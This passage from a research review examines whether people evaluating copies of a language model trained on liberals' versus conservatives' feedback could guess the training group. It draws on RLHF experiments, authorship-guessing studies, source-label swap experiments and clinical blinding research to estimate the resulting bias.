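The synthetic users were more uniform than real people. If 60% of Democrats choose A on a two-option question and 60% of Republicans choose B, every synthetic Democrat prefers A and every synthetic Republican prefers B. A therefore wins in 90% of the training pairs when the audience is 90% Democratic, and in 10% when it is 90% Republican.

If real raters followed their own opinions, some Democrats would choose B and some Republicans would choose A. Option A would then win 58% of the time with the Democratic audience and 42% with the Republican one, so the difference between the two sets of labels would shrink from 80 percentage points to 16. Törnberg and colleagues call their feedback a deliberately strong test and list sampling the variety of opinion within each party as an important extension.

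An audience that is 90% from one party is more lopsided than many real ones, though less lopsided than the design in which only liberals train one copy of the model and only conservatives train the other. The researchers also trained and tested on the questions with the widest partisan gaps. Two copies trained on human ratings of everyday questions would probably differ less in their stated positions.

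The synthetic users could not express a preference for a tone or format, because the procedure ranked candidate answers only by the option each one selected. If the Democratic-trained copy became chattier, it would be because the candidate answers that selected certain options happened to be chattier. The experiment did not measure style. Human raters reward whatever they like in an answer, so their feedback could produce cues of tone that this design excluded.

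### How much is chance

Two copies of a model can answer differently even if the same group trains both, because training involves random choices. Even small ones can change which option a model picks when it has no strong tendency either way. In their main experiment, Törnberg and colleagues did not train separate copies on the same party mix, and they acknowledge that some of the 12% to 41% may come from this randomness. The consistent political direction of the differences is better evidence that the feedback mattered.

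The researchers' small Qwen experiment lets them partly check how much of the divergence comes from randomness. They gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. Once both copies learned entirely from that common pool, though from separate random draws of users, they disagreed on 3.8% of questions, compared with 31.9% under separate partisan feedback. If the same held for the larger models, randomness would account for a small part of their divergence. But this was one run of a different model with different training settings, so it cannot replace the missing control.

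Random differences between copies can also weaken blinding. Suppose one copy happens to pick up a habit of ending its answers with a question. The habit doesn't tell an evaluator which group trained the copy, but it lets her recognise that copy's answers. If one of them contains a partisan sentence, she could then work out which group was behind them all, even if the team gave each answer its own code. A study should therefore check whether evaluators can sort the answers by copy, as well as whether they can name the groups.

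Two copies of the model trained on the same mixed feedback would also be useful during the evaluation. If evaluators confidently attribute one copy to liberals and the other to conservatives, they are responding to accidents of training or to stereotypes.

### Topics that the feedback never covered

A team might keep evaluators blind by avoiding the subjects on which the raters gave feedback, unless the differences carry over to other subjects. Törnberg and colleagues tested whether they do. They divided political questions into four areas: foreign policy; government and media; economic policy and welfare; and culture, identity and immigration. They removed one area at a time before training, then tested the copies only on that area.

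The Qwen copies still chose different options on 39.8% of questions, or 33.7% when the researchers reworded the instructions. About two-thirds of their directional gap remained with one wording and more than four-fifths with the other. Mistral's copies showed a stable political difference mainly on economic policy and welfare. For GPT-OSS, the direction of the difference varied with the subject and the wording. The foreign policy test had only eight usable questions, so its results are especially uncertain.

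For some models, then, an answer about taxes could reveal which group's feedback trained a copy, even if that feedback was about immigration. But all four areas were political, and the experiment did not cover subjects like cooking or bicycle repair. A partisan difference could plausibly spread from one party issue to another, since people who agree on one often agree on the other, but there is much less reason to expect it in a recipe.

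An evaluator who mentions her politics in a prompt may also be less able to tell which group's feedback trained a model. In an exploratory experiment, the researchers trained one copy of each model on balanced feedback in which every question stated whether the user was a Democrat or a Republican. Mistral then gave the two kinds of user different answers on about 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so on about 3% to 4%. If evaluators write their own prompts, as participants in the PRISM study did, some may mention their politics. A model with this tendency could then give a liberal evaluator a liberal-sounding answer whichever group had trained it, and she would guess "liberal" for both groups' copies.

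### Panels that overlap

Many comparisons involve groups that differ less than Democrats and Republicans do. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used the PRISM ratings to test the effect of making a panel of raters more like the US population. They chose 145 of the 1,394 raters by sortition, a lottery with quotas for traits such as age, religion and education. They then trained separate copies of Llama models on the panel's ratings and on everyone's ratings.

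GPT-5.2 ranked the copies' answers by how well they followed 75 principles that a separate, broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans helped write. With the largest model (8 billion parameters), the panel's copy beat the copy trained on everyone in 61.8% of comparisons. A third copy was trained on all the ratings, with more weight given to people the lottery was more likely to select. It beat the copy trained on everyone in only 52.0% of comparisons.

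The difference between 61.8% and 52.0% may not be due entirely to the people in the panel. The panel's copy learned from about a tenth as many pairs, which the researchers repeated to keep the number of training steps equal, and its internal numbers moved further from those of the starting model. When Sana and colleagues shortened its training to compensate, the copies ranked in the same order, but some of the gaps between them shrank. Only 56 of the panel's 145 raters took part from the United States, fewer than its quotas might suggest.

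Even a win rate of 61.8% would not mean that people could identify the panel. GPT-5.2 was choosing the answer that better followed a principle, and an evaluator might agree with its choice without any idea whose feedback had trained the copy. If the groups were liberals and conservatives, evaluators could use their stereotypes to guess the group from a similar difference in the answers, but they have no ready stereotype of how a demographically balanced panel talks.

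An older study gives reason to doubt that a group's own model suits it best. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) had 1,000 people judge pairs of online comments that mentioned different social groups, such as two religions, and say whether a moderator should treat both comments alike. They then trained classifiers, which predict labels and do not write text, on the judgements of different demographic groups. The classifiers behaved differently depending on who had supplied the labels, but a classifier trained on one group's judgements usually predicted that group's judgements no better than classifiers trained on other groups.

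Chat models may not follow the same pattern, because predicting a label is a narrower task than writing an answer. If they do, liberals could have little reason to prefer the liberal copy's answers, and a modest false gap could make up most of the own-group preference a study reports. A difference between two copies shows only that training changed their answers, and the group may not want that change.

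### Who scored the answers

Törnberg and colleagues needed no judge, because a program could read which option each copy had selected and look up that option's support in the survey. Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rank each set of answers five times, shuffling the order each time. The five rankings agreed well, which shows that GPT-5.2 was consistent but not that people would have ranked the answers the same way.

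Ali and colleagues came closest to using human evaluators. Their two experts scored 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. The researchers do not report whether the experts knew which group's feedback had trained each copy. Their published instructions for scoring toxicity gave GPT-4o-mini a definition and an answer, without naming a group.

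The error rate of about 15% is also large compared with a difference of five percentage points. If GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes equally often on both copies, its ratings probably understate the difference between them. If it tends to mistake one copy's habits, such as opening with an apology, for emotional awareness, its ratings could show a difference that human readers would not see. Fifty answers spread over many copies cannot show which of these is happening.

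Machine scores can also miss cues that matter for blinding. A toxicity score would not register a phrase such as "hard-working taxpayers", which a person might immediately associate with conservatives. However, a program that scores thousands of answers can detect a shift in tone too slight for someone who reads twenty to notice.

Törnberg and colleagues call for a blinded experiment in which people choose between model copies trained on Democrats' feedback and copies trained on Republicans' feedback. They have not released their copies, but their code is public and the starting models are open, so another team could recreate them. Asking participants afterwards to guess which party's feedback trained each copy would add little to the cost.

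## Studies of whether people can tell a group from a text

Experiments on guessing a writer's gender, age or party from text give a rough idea of how often an evaluator could guess which group's feedback trained a model. People who read 20 to 40 tweets guess the writer's gender correctly 71% to 76% of the time, and people who read four words about a political party can often tell which party the writer supports. But those writers usually belonged to the group being guessed. An evaluator's task is harder because the model wrote the text, and members of the group, such as liberals or conservatives, only rated the answers it learned from.

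### Style

Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, set up an online game in which players read a Dutch Twitter user's tweets and guessed the user's gender and age. The researchers had replaced names in the tweets with similar ones and removed links. The game covered 200 users, about half of them female, and produced 41,989 usable guesses. Players who made at least seven guesses were right about gender 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

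English tweets gave a similar result. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, paid American workers on a crowdsourcing website to judge 2,607 Twitter users from 20 tweets each. Individual guesses about gender were right 75.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for always answering "female".

Age was harder to guess. Flekova and colleagues' workers were off by 7.3 years on average, and guessing the sample's average age for every writer would have raised that error to only 8.6 years. The Dutch players underestimated the ages of older users. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people between about 30 and 55 write in the most standard way because of pressure to conform at work, so their writing gives readers fewer clues to their age.

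The Dutch players had strong ideas about how girls write. One 15-year-old girl used hearts and stretched spellings (in translation, "Hiiiiii cutiesss!"), and 96% of the 220 players who read her tweets guessed that she was female. Players applied the same ideas to a 16-year-old boy who also used a heart and wrote "lalaloveya", and 77% of 181 wrongly guessed that he was a girl. He talked mostly with female friends on Twitter and may have picked up their style.

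### Dialect

Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999), in *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, found that the word "hello" could be enough for listeners to recognise a speaker's dialect, and that people faced housing discrimination on the basis of telephone conversations alone. A written "hello" looks the same in every accent, so results from speech are weak evidence of how well people could identify a group from a chatbot's written answers.

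Linguists study reactions to dialect with the matched-guise technique, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in 1960. One speaker records the same passage in two languages or dialects, and listeners rate what they think are two different speakers. Since the speaker and the meaning stay the same, a difference in the ratings must come from the language or dialect. *Methods for exploring the social consequences of listening* describes a version that uses minimal pairs, which are recordings that differ in just one feature.

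A research team could easily run a matched-guise test with text, for example by writing one answer about fixing a puncture in both British and American English. The test measures how people react to a dialect, so the team would also have to ask readers which group they think the dialect belongs to.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) came closer to that question in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, which studied African American English. Many Black Americans use this variety of English, which has its own grammatical patterns, such as double negatives and leaving out forms of "to be". The researchers showed 228 Black American annotators the opening of an interview or tweet and a continuation from either the original speaker or a language model. Without knowing the source, the annotators rated how far they agreed that the continuation sounded like something a Black American would say, from −2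 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Source of the opening | Real continuation | GPT-4o-mini's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with Black Americans | 0.39 | 1.01 |
| Tweets in African American English | −0.30 | 0.79 |
| Radio interviews in mainstream English | 0.15 | 0.21 |

These readers rated GPT-4o-mini's imitations of African American English as sounding more "Black" than real examples. They tended to disagree that the real tweets sounded like a Black American, and found the radio interviews slightly more plausible. Readers who expect a Black writer to use a lot of dialect could therefore be most confident in their guess when a model exaggerates the dialect, and could fail to recognize a Black writer who uses little. The readers gave ratings rather than guesses, so the results don't include an accuracy rate. The researchers also told the models to write in African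 American English and showed them examples, while raters giving feedback do neither.

People don't always rate a model higher when they recognise their own group's dialect in its text. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), speakers of African American English trusted a model that used standard American English slightly more than one that used their own dialect, by 0.19 standard deviations, and found the standard English model more satisfying and less frustrating. Among participants who used queer slang, trust in the two models did not differ significantly. If evaluators in the two-copy study reacted like the speakers of African American English, a dialect cue would lead them to rate the copy their own group had trained lower.

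Replacing human evaluators with a language model would not avoid the problem. Hofmann and colleagues, cited by Sandoval and colleagues, adapted the matched-guise technique to language models and found that the models associated African American English with negative stereotypes.

### Topics

Flekova and colleagues checked which topics readers treated as signs of a writer's gender and how well those topics predicted it. Readers took sports, politics, business and technology as signs of a man, and feelings, shopping, housework and beauty as signs of a woman. These associations were all correct on average, but readers relied on them too heavily. For example, a cluster of words including "nation", "rally" and "defend" correlated at 0.28 with the writer being male and at 0.37 with readers guessing that the writer was male.

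The readers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, averaging 3.47 when they were right and 2.84 when they were wrong. This supports the assumption in the model of the false gap that readers tend to be more confident when they guess correctly.

Readers were more confident when tweets mentioned hair dye or grocery shopping, but they overestimated how strongly these topics indicated that the writer was a woman. Many of their confident mistakes were probably about men who tweeted about such things. Readers also treated golf as a sign of an older writer, although it had no significant relationship with age in this sample, and they wrongly associated anger with youth.

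Evaluators may likewise exaggerate real but small differences between political groups. If an answer about choosing a school dwells on discipline, an evaluator might feel sure that conservatives trained the copy that wrote it, even if the liberal-trained copy mentions discipline almost as often.

### Stated values

Readers can sometimes tell a writer's politics from just four words. *Out of One, Many* (2022) used an earlier survey in which Americans each listed four words describing Republicans or Democrats. For each respondent, the researchers wrote a short first-person description that included their party and ideology. They gave it to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and had it list four words of its own. 2,873 readers guessed whether a Republican, a Democrat or an Independent had written each list.

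Readers guessed correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options. Writing as a strong Democrat, GPT-3 described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic, which leaves little doubt about the supposed writer's side. Writing as a strong Republican, it described Republicans as conservative, male, white and Christian. A Democrat could easily have written that list too, so readers might well guess wrong.

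The readers could not tell which lists came from a machine. They thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. A model's text can therefore convey a political party without seeming more or less artificial than text written by people.

These results probably overstate how well evaluators could guess which group's feedback trained a model. The researchers told GPT-3 which party to speak for and asked it to describe the parties, a task on which partisans differ sharply. A model trained on ratings isn't told which group to speak for, and people ask chatbots about many topics besides the political parties.

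*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a more recent study, measured approval of models' political answers. For every model except Grok, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did. The two sides clearly reacted to something in the answers, but a conservative can dislike an answer about policing without forming any view of who trained the model.

### Whether familiarity helps

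An evaluator might recognise a model trained by her own group more easily than an outsider would, because she knows how people in the group talk. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) gives some support to this idea. Researchers trained GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett, then asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. Participants saw Dennett's answer to a question alongside four of the model's and tried to pick out the real one.

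The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time, and 302 readers of a philosophy blog did so 48% of the time. The rate for 98 ordinary participants was 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's.

If a reader either recognises the real answer or picks at random, the experts must have recognised Dennett's answer 39% of the time. With only two answers to choose from, as when guessing between two groups, they would have been right about 69% of the time, and the ordinary participants about 53%.

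The study suggests that familiarity with a writer helps people notice differences that others miss, but it doesn't show that liberals would recognise a model trained on liberals' ratings. The experts had read a great deal by one man, and millions of liberals don't share a single style that someone could learn in the same way. The experts were also separating a real person's answers from imitations, whereas an evaluator compares two versions of the same model. The gap between experts and ordinary participants may be partly due to their instructions, because the ordinary participants had to find the answer by "an actual human philosopher" rather than by Dennett.

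Practice seems to help less than knowledge of the subject. Players in the study by Nguyen and colleagues saw the right answer after every guess but showed no sign of improving, though the longest sessions had only 18 guesses. In the experiment by Flekova and colleagues, workers who judged more Twitter users were no more accurate about gender than those who judged fewer.

*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) asked people whether a person or a language model had written a piece of news text. Overall they could not tell, but people with expertise in the subject were more accurate. Political orientation made no difference. But the researchers measured orientation with a single question and did not choose politically balanced texts, so the study can't settle whether liberals are better than conservatives at spotting a liberal's text.

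People also don't always recognise their own group's writing. In a study by Sandoval and colleagues, Black annotators did not think the real tweets sounded Black. A team therefore shouldn't assume that liberals will identify the liberal-trained copy more accurately than conservatives will.

### Many answers from the same copy

A weak cue can become more useful to an evaluator as she reads more answers. Suppose she can guess the feedback group correctly from a single answer 55% of the time. She reads 25 answers that she knows came from the same copy, makes a separate guess about each one, and goes with the majority. If the guesses are independent, her chance of getting at least 13 of them right is

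P = Σ (k from 13 to 25) C(25, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(25−k) ≈ 0.69,

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k guesses are right. For a liberal with a g of 5, moving from 55% to 69% right guesses about each copy raises the false gap from 1 point to 3.8.

She can guess even more accurately by comparing the copies. If she knows that liberals trained one and conservatives trained the other, each answer from either copy is evidence about both. With 25 independent answers from each, the majority of her 50 guesses would be right about 76% of the time.

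But real guesses are not independent, because all the answers from one copy share its habits and the evaluator applies the same stereotypes to each. If she thinks liberals are chatty and the conservative copy is the chatty one, reading more answers will make her surer of the wrong group.

In the tweet experiments, people often made the same mistakes, which limited how much it helped to ask more of them. For example, asking more people doesn't correct the mistake when a boy writes in a way that most people associate with girls. Nine workers judged each Twitter user in Flekova and colleagues' gender experiment. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 96% of the time. It was right 85.8% of the time, and going from five workers to nine barely helped. Nguyen and colleagues had about 210 guesses for each user, and the majority was still right for only 84%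 of users.

The figures from Flekova and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of how correlated the workers' mistakes were. Any two workers agreed about a user's gender 70% of the time, but would have agreed 63% of the time if their mistakes had been independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.18 between one worker being right and another being right. The table shows how a correlation of 0.2 would affect the results of an evaluator who is right 55% of the time about a single answer.

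| Answers read from one copy | Majority right, independent guesses | Majority right, correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 59% | 57% |
| 25 | 69% | 58% |
| 101 | 84% | 59% |

With a correlation of 0.2, the evaluator gains little after the first few answers. That value is only a plausible guess, because it comes from different people reading the same tweets, whereas here one person reads different answers.

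A majority vote can also understate what she learns, because it gives an openly partisan answer no more weight than a bland one.

Fatigue may make an evaluator's guesses worse in long sessions. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy fell after about 30 items and participants increasingly answered "fake", which the researchers took as a sign of fatigue.

### Writing a text and rating one

Tweets contain the writer's own wording and facts about the writer's life. Readers in Flekova and colleagues' study were especially confident about gender when a tweet mentioned a family relationship, such as a husband, and a chatbot has no family relationships. Twenty tweets also usually give a reader more evidence than one short answer does. Evaluators will therefore probably identify a feedback group from a single answer less often than readers identified gender from tweets.

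In one respect, a trained copy might be easier to identify than a person, because individuals often depart from their group's habits. One 40-year-old woman in the Dutch game tweeted about politics without hearts or stretched spellings, and only 46% of players guessed that she was female. A copy trained on hundreds of people's ratings learns what they tend to have in common, so it could be more typical of the group than most of its members. It might also exaggerate the group's traits, as GPT-4o-mini seems to have done with African American English.

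The training experiments show little sign of exaggeration when real people supply the ratings, since the models Ali and colleagues trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed only slightly in tone.

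## Experiments that reveal, hide or swap the source label

To calculate the false gap, a team also needs g, the number of points by which a guess shifts a score. Researchers can measure how much a belief about the source changes a judgement by showing people the same text under different labels. In two such experiments, changing the label shifted people's choices by about 14 and 15 percentage points. But the labels named an author or a news outlet, and none of the experiments below told people whose ratings had trained a model.

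### Why the labels need to be swapped

A team could randomly assign its evaluators to three arms. The first sees the two copies' answers without labels, the second sees them with true labels, and the third sees them with swapped labels, so the conservative copy's answers are labeled "trained on liberals' feedback".

Suppose liberals really prefer the liberal copy's answers by 3 points. Suppose also that a label naming their own side raises a score by 5 points, and one naming the other side lowers it by 5. The table uses these invented numbers to show what liberals' scores would be in each arm.

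| Labels | Shift in liberal copy's score | Shift in conservative copy's score | Liberal copy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | +5 | −5 | 13 |
| Swapped | −5 | +5 | −7 |
| None, with 60% of guesses right | +1 | −1 | 5 |

If the team used only true labels, it could not tell whether liberals liked the answers or the label, because the two always appear together. Swapping the labels lets the team measure each effect separately. The average of the leads under true and swapped labels is 3 points, which is the preference for the content. Half the difference between those leads is 10 points, which is how much the true labels inflate the lead.

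Comparing true labels with no labels would show a difference of only 8 points, because some evaluators who see no labels still guess the source. Their ratings give a lead of 5 points, which is 2 more than the content preference, and guessing creates this false gap. Comparing all three arms can therefore show how much bias remains when a team only hides the labels.

This works only if evaluators believe the swapped labels. Evaluators are also surer of the source when they see a label than when they guess, so the labelled arms probably overstate how much a guess would change their scores.

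### The same passage by a person or a machine

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested revealed, hidden and swapped labels. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one short story about a bus passenger in 99 different styles. They picked 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Each of 556 participants read five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the style. Participants in the unlabelled arm saw the passages marked only "A" and "B", and nothing in the task mentioned AI.

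The researchers gave the same task to 13 AI models. In a second study, 14 models judged passages that all 14 had written. The table shows how often each set of evaluators chose the AI's passage over Queneau's.

| Evaluators | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 AI models, GPT-4's passages | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
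| 14 AI models, passages by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's passages when they didn't know the source, but the preference disappeared when they did. The two labelled results average 54.7%, almost the same as the unlabelled 55.3%, so there is no sign that people in the unlabelled arm were guessing which passage came from a machine and marking it down.

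The human label named Queneau and his translator, so some participants may have been rewarding a literary reputation. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but that follow-up tested only AI models, so it is unknown how much of the 13.7 points came from Queneau's name.

All 13 models were more biased than the human participants. A team that uses a language model as a judge should therefore hide the labels from it at least as carefully as it would from human evaluators.

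The models favoured text with a human label, which also shows that a label can matter without loyalty to one's own group. They may have learned that people value human writing more. Liberals and conservatives might likewise share a belief about which side trains better models, which would not create an own-group preference. Researchers need labels that name a side to find out whether people favour their own.

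### Labels that name a political side

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) came closest to labelling a model's training. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of those beliefs with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view. The researchers measured agreement with the belief on a 0-to-4 scale before and after three rounds of conversation.

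Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens. The control group saw no information. A second group read that AI systems may be biased, without being told in which direction. A third read that models like ChatGPT often learn from material slanted towards the party the participant opposed. The examples given were mainstream media and progressive websites for Republicans, and cable news, X and conservative websites for Democrats. A fourth group read the same warning and facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

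In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about training data and by 0.86 after the version that included Altman. The warnings therefore cut ChatGPT's persuasion by 23% (uncertainty range 9% to 35%) and 28% (16% to 40%). These ranges overlap heavily, so the photograph and Altman's donations may have added little. The undirected warning had almost no effect, which suggests people were reacting to the claim that the model leaned against their side.

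The researchers described the same model, ChatGPT, as left-leaning to Republicans and right-leaning to Democrats, which is similar to swapping the label. The effect did not differ significantly between the parties. No participant read that ChatGPT leaned towards their own side, so the results show only the penalty for the other side and not any bonus for one's own.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in the effect between strong and weak partisans, or between people with more and less hostility towards the other party. If party loyalty caused the effect, we might expect strong partisans to react most. Some participants may instead have thought it sensible to be careful with a slanted source. The motive makes little difference for a blinded comparison, because an evaluator who marks down a sound answer out of distrust for the people who trained the model is still judging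 the source.

The stronger version of the warning also led participants to write and argue more, so ChatGPT had different messages to answer. If evaluators chat freely with each copy of a model, their beliefs about who trained it could therefore change its answers as well as their scores. Giving every evaluator the same stored answers avoids this.

In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented Facebook posts. In a design called a conjoint experiment, they randomly varied each post's news outlet (Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious "AI News"), named author, headline slant (political), issue and number of likes. Half the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

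Participants trusted posts from an outlet on their own side 64% of the time, compared with 41% for AI News and 40% for an outlet on the opposing side. Some of the gap between own-side outlets and AI News probably came from other features of the posts. Fox News never carried a pro-Democratic headline, MSNBC never carried a pro-Republican one, and AI News never named a human author. With the other features held constant, naming an own-side outlet instead of AI News raised trust by 15 percentage points and willingness to read by 8.

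The preference for friendly outlets was about as strong for posts about veterans and infrastructure as for posts about abortion and immigration. Political labels might therefore affect scores even on less divisive questions. But the headlines about infrastructure could have a political slant, so the experiment can't show how a party label would affect scores for a nonpolitical answer, such as one about fixing a puncture.

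Zoizner and colleagues left out the mismatched headlines because readers would have found them implausible. A team that swaps the labels on two copies of a model has the same problem with openly partisan answers, and those are the answers for which it most needs to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the content.

### When the text outweighs the label

A source label can shift a judgement slightly or reverse it completely, as Cohen (2003) found in *Party Over Policy*. He gave liberal and conservative students a news report about a proposed welfare programme. One version offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, along with food stamps, housing subsidies and college tuition. The other offered $250 a month and few other benefits. The report also stated that 95% of House members from one party supported the programme, compared with 10% from the other.

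The table shows the students' average support on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Policy and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals supported even the harsh programme when Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported even the generous one when Republicans backed it. In a second study, liberals who saw no party information preferred the generous programme, by 4.75 to 3.31. Liberals whose report said that Democrats backed the harsh programme and Republicans backed the generous one preferred the harsh programme, by 5.00 to 3.20.

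These experiments probably exaggerate what a label would do to an evaluator of AI answers. Cohen chose committed partisans with strong feelings about welfare, and the groups were small, with 72 students remaining in the first analysis. The reports also quoted politicians' arguments, so the students were reacting to more than a party's name. When Cohen removed the quotations and gave 29 liberals only the percentages, Democratic opposition still lowered support for the generous programme, from 5.20 to 4.07. Supporters can also learn something about a policy from their party's near-unanimous vote. A label identifying some anonymous Democrats as the raters of a chatbot's answers would carry much less authority.

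Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, reported two experiments with more optimistic results. When people had information about a policy, it affected their attitudes at least as much as party leaders' cues did. A newer study by Ryan McKay and a colleague, described in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), also found that clear policy information weakened the influence of party cues. Encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference.

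Cohen's students had plenty of detail and remembered it accurately, so more information alone cannot explain why Bullock and Cohen disagree. Cohen chose committed partisans, which may be part of the reason. He also expected labels to matter more when a policy is open to interpretation, and a welfare programme is complicated enough for a supporter and an opponent to notice different things in it.

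Bullock found that party cues did not inhibit thought about policy. Similarly, in Cohen's third study, conservatives who knew the parties' positions reported reading as carefully as those who did not, and recalled about as many details. A team therefore can't rule out label bias by checking that its evaluators paid attention. McKay's result suggests that asking them to think carefully may not remove the bias.

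Evaluators of AI answers can read the text itself, which should limit a label's influence, especially when they can check the text against a clear rule. One passage in Haverals and Martin's experiment was supposed to avoid the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. People chose that version 18% of the time when it was labeled as human-written and 39% of the time when it was labeled correctly. The human label didn't increase its appeal, though with only about 30 people in each arm, the drop could be chance. AI models, by contrast, chose it 64% of the time under the human label and 29% under the correct one.

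Answers about rent control or policing rarely have such a simple test, and without one, a label can change what a reader takes the text to mean. In Cohen's fourth study, a party's position changed both the facts that students assumed about a policy and the moral values they associated with it. A conservative might see a job-training scheme as teaching useful skills if they thought Republicans supported it, but as wasting money if they thought Democrats did.

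Haverals and Martin found a similar change in the reasons that AI models gave for their choices. They compared 5,846 pairs of explanations, in which the same model discussed the same two passages under true and swapped labels. When both explanations in a pair discussed how well the passages followed a formal rule, the argument favoured a different passage after the swap in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so the reasons they gave may not have influenced the choice.

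Evaluators may cite an answer's content to explain their scores even when the label has shaped their judgement. The students in Cohen's studies said that the details of the proposal and their own philosophy had influenced them far more than their party had. In the second study, students who saw the parties' positions did not rate the influence of party significantly higher than students who had not seen them. Asking evaluators whether the training group affected their scores would probably miss much of the bias, but comparing scores for the same answer under different labels would not require evaluators to know what influenced them.

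### Liking an answer without knowing its source

People may also rate an answer highly because they agree with it. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, measured this without a source label. They had 1,000 people in the UK chat for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 about one of five topics, such as higher taxes for the rich or spending on space exploration. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the proposal, but did not tell participants this.

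Participants rated the model as more competent and trustworthy when it shared their opinion. A one-standard-deviation increase in agreement was associated with an increase of 0.19 standard deviations in perceived competence and 0.22 in trust. They also found an agreeing model warmer and more satisfying to talk to.

This is a preference about content, which blinding should leave in place. Some participants could have guessed who had made the model so opinionated, but nothing in the task suggested an answer.

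Agreement affected even the competence ratings, which might seem less political than ratings of how much people liked the model. A team therefore can't remove content preference by asking evaluators to judge only competence. The liberal copy's higher competence score among liberals also doesn't prove that they knew who had trained it.

The effect would probably be weaker for copies trained on different groups' ratings. Eder and colleagues told their model which side to argue, and a GPT-5 judge identified the assigned opinion in all 50 test conversations. The copies that Törnberg and colleagues trained on partisan feedback still chose the same option on most political questions.

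Disagreeing with a model and distrusting its source may affect people differently. Eder and colleagues' participants rated a disagreeing model as less persuasive than an agreeing one, yet it changed their opinions more. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about the source made people rate ChatGPT as less persuasive and change their opinions less. The comparison is loose because people who already agree with a model have less reason to move towards it.

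To measure the effects of label and content at once, a team could show liberals and conservatives two answers about rent control, one for it and one against, each with either a liberal or a conservative label. Comparing ratings of the same answer under different labels would show the effect of the label, and comparing ratings of the two answers under the same label would show the effect of content. If the label mattered more on one answer than on the other, the team could check whether evaluators had found one of the combinations of answer and label hard to believe.

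### Clinical assessors who know the treatment

Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed clinical trials in which some assessors knew which patients had received the treatment and others did not. Both groups judged the same outcome in the same patients, so a consistent difference between their results is good evidence that knowing the treatment influenced the judgement. On average, the unblinded assessors reported larger benefits.

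The later MetaBLIND study (2020) compared blinded trials with unblinded trials of similar treatments and found no clear average difference in their results, which casts doubt on the idea that this bias is usually large. It covered many more trials, but blinded and unblinded trials can differ in other ways, such as how carefully researchers ran them. Trials that use two sets of assessors may also be unusual, perhaps because their researchers expected bias. The clinical evidence therefore supports checking for bias in a particular study more than assuming a standard amount.

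An average difference near zero would be even less reassuring in a political comparison. Clinical assessors often hope that the new treatment works, so their errors tend to favour it. Liberal and conservative evaluators may hope for opposite results, so their errors could cancel out in the average. The team would have to compare labelled and unlabelled scores separately for each side.

### Naming the people who gave the ratings

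DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment gives the best available hint of how much a label about training might change evaluators' scores. People who saw the stronger warning rated ChatGPT 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive than the control group did. If evaluators' scores on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, an effect of that size would be about 6 points, close to the 5 points assumed in the earlier examples of the false gap.

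That figure could easily be wrong for a feedback group. The warning was explicit and came with a photograph, whereas an evaluator in a blinded study can only guess which group's feedback trained the model. The warning also described the material a model had learned from, and readers might reasonably expect a model trained on partisan websites to repeat their claims. Evaluators might worry less about people who only rated a model's answers. But "conservatives rated this model's answers" names a group of people, and a liberal may react more strongly to that than to a list of websites.

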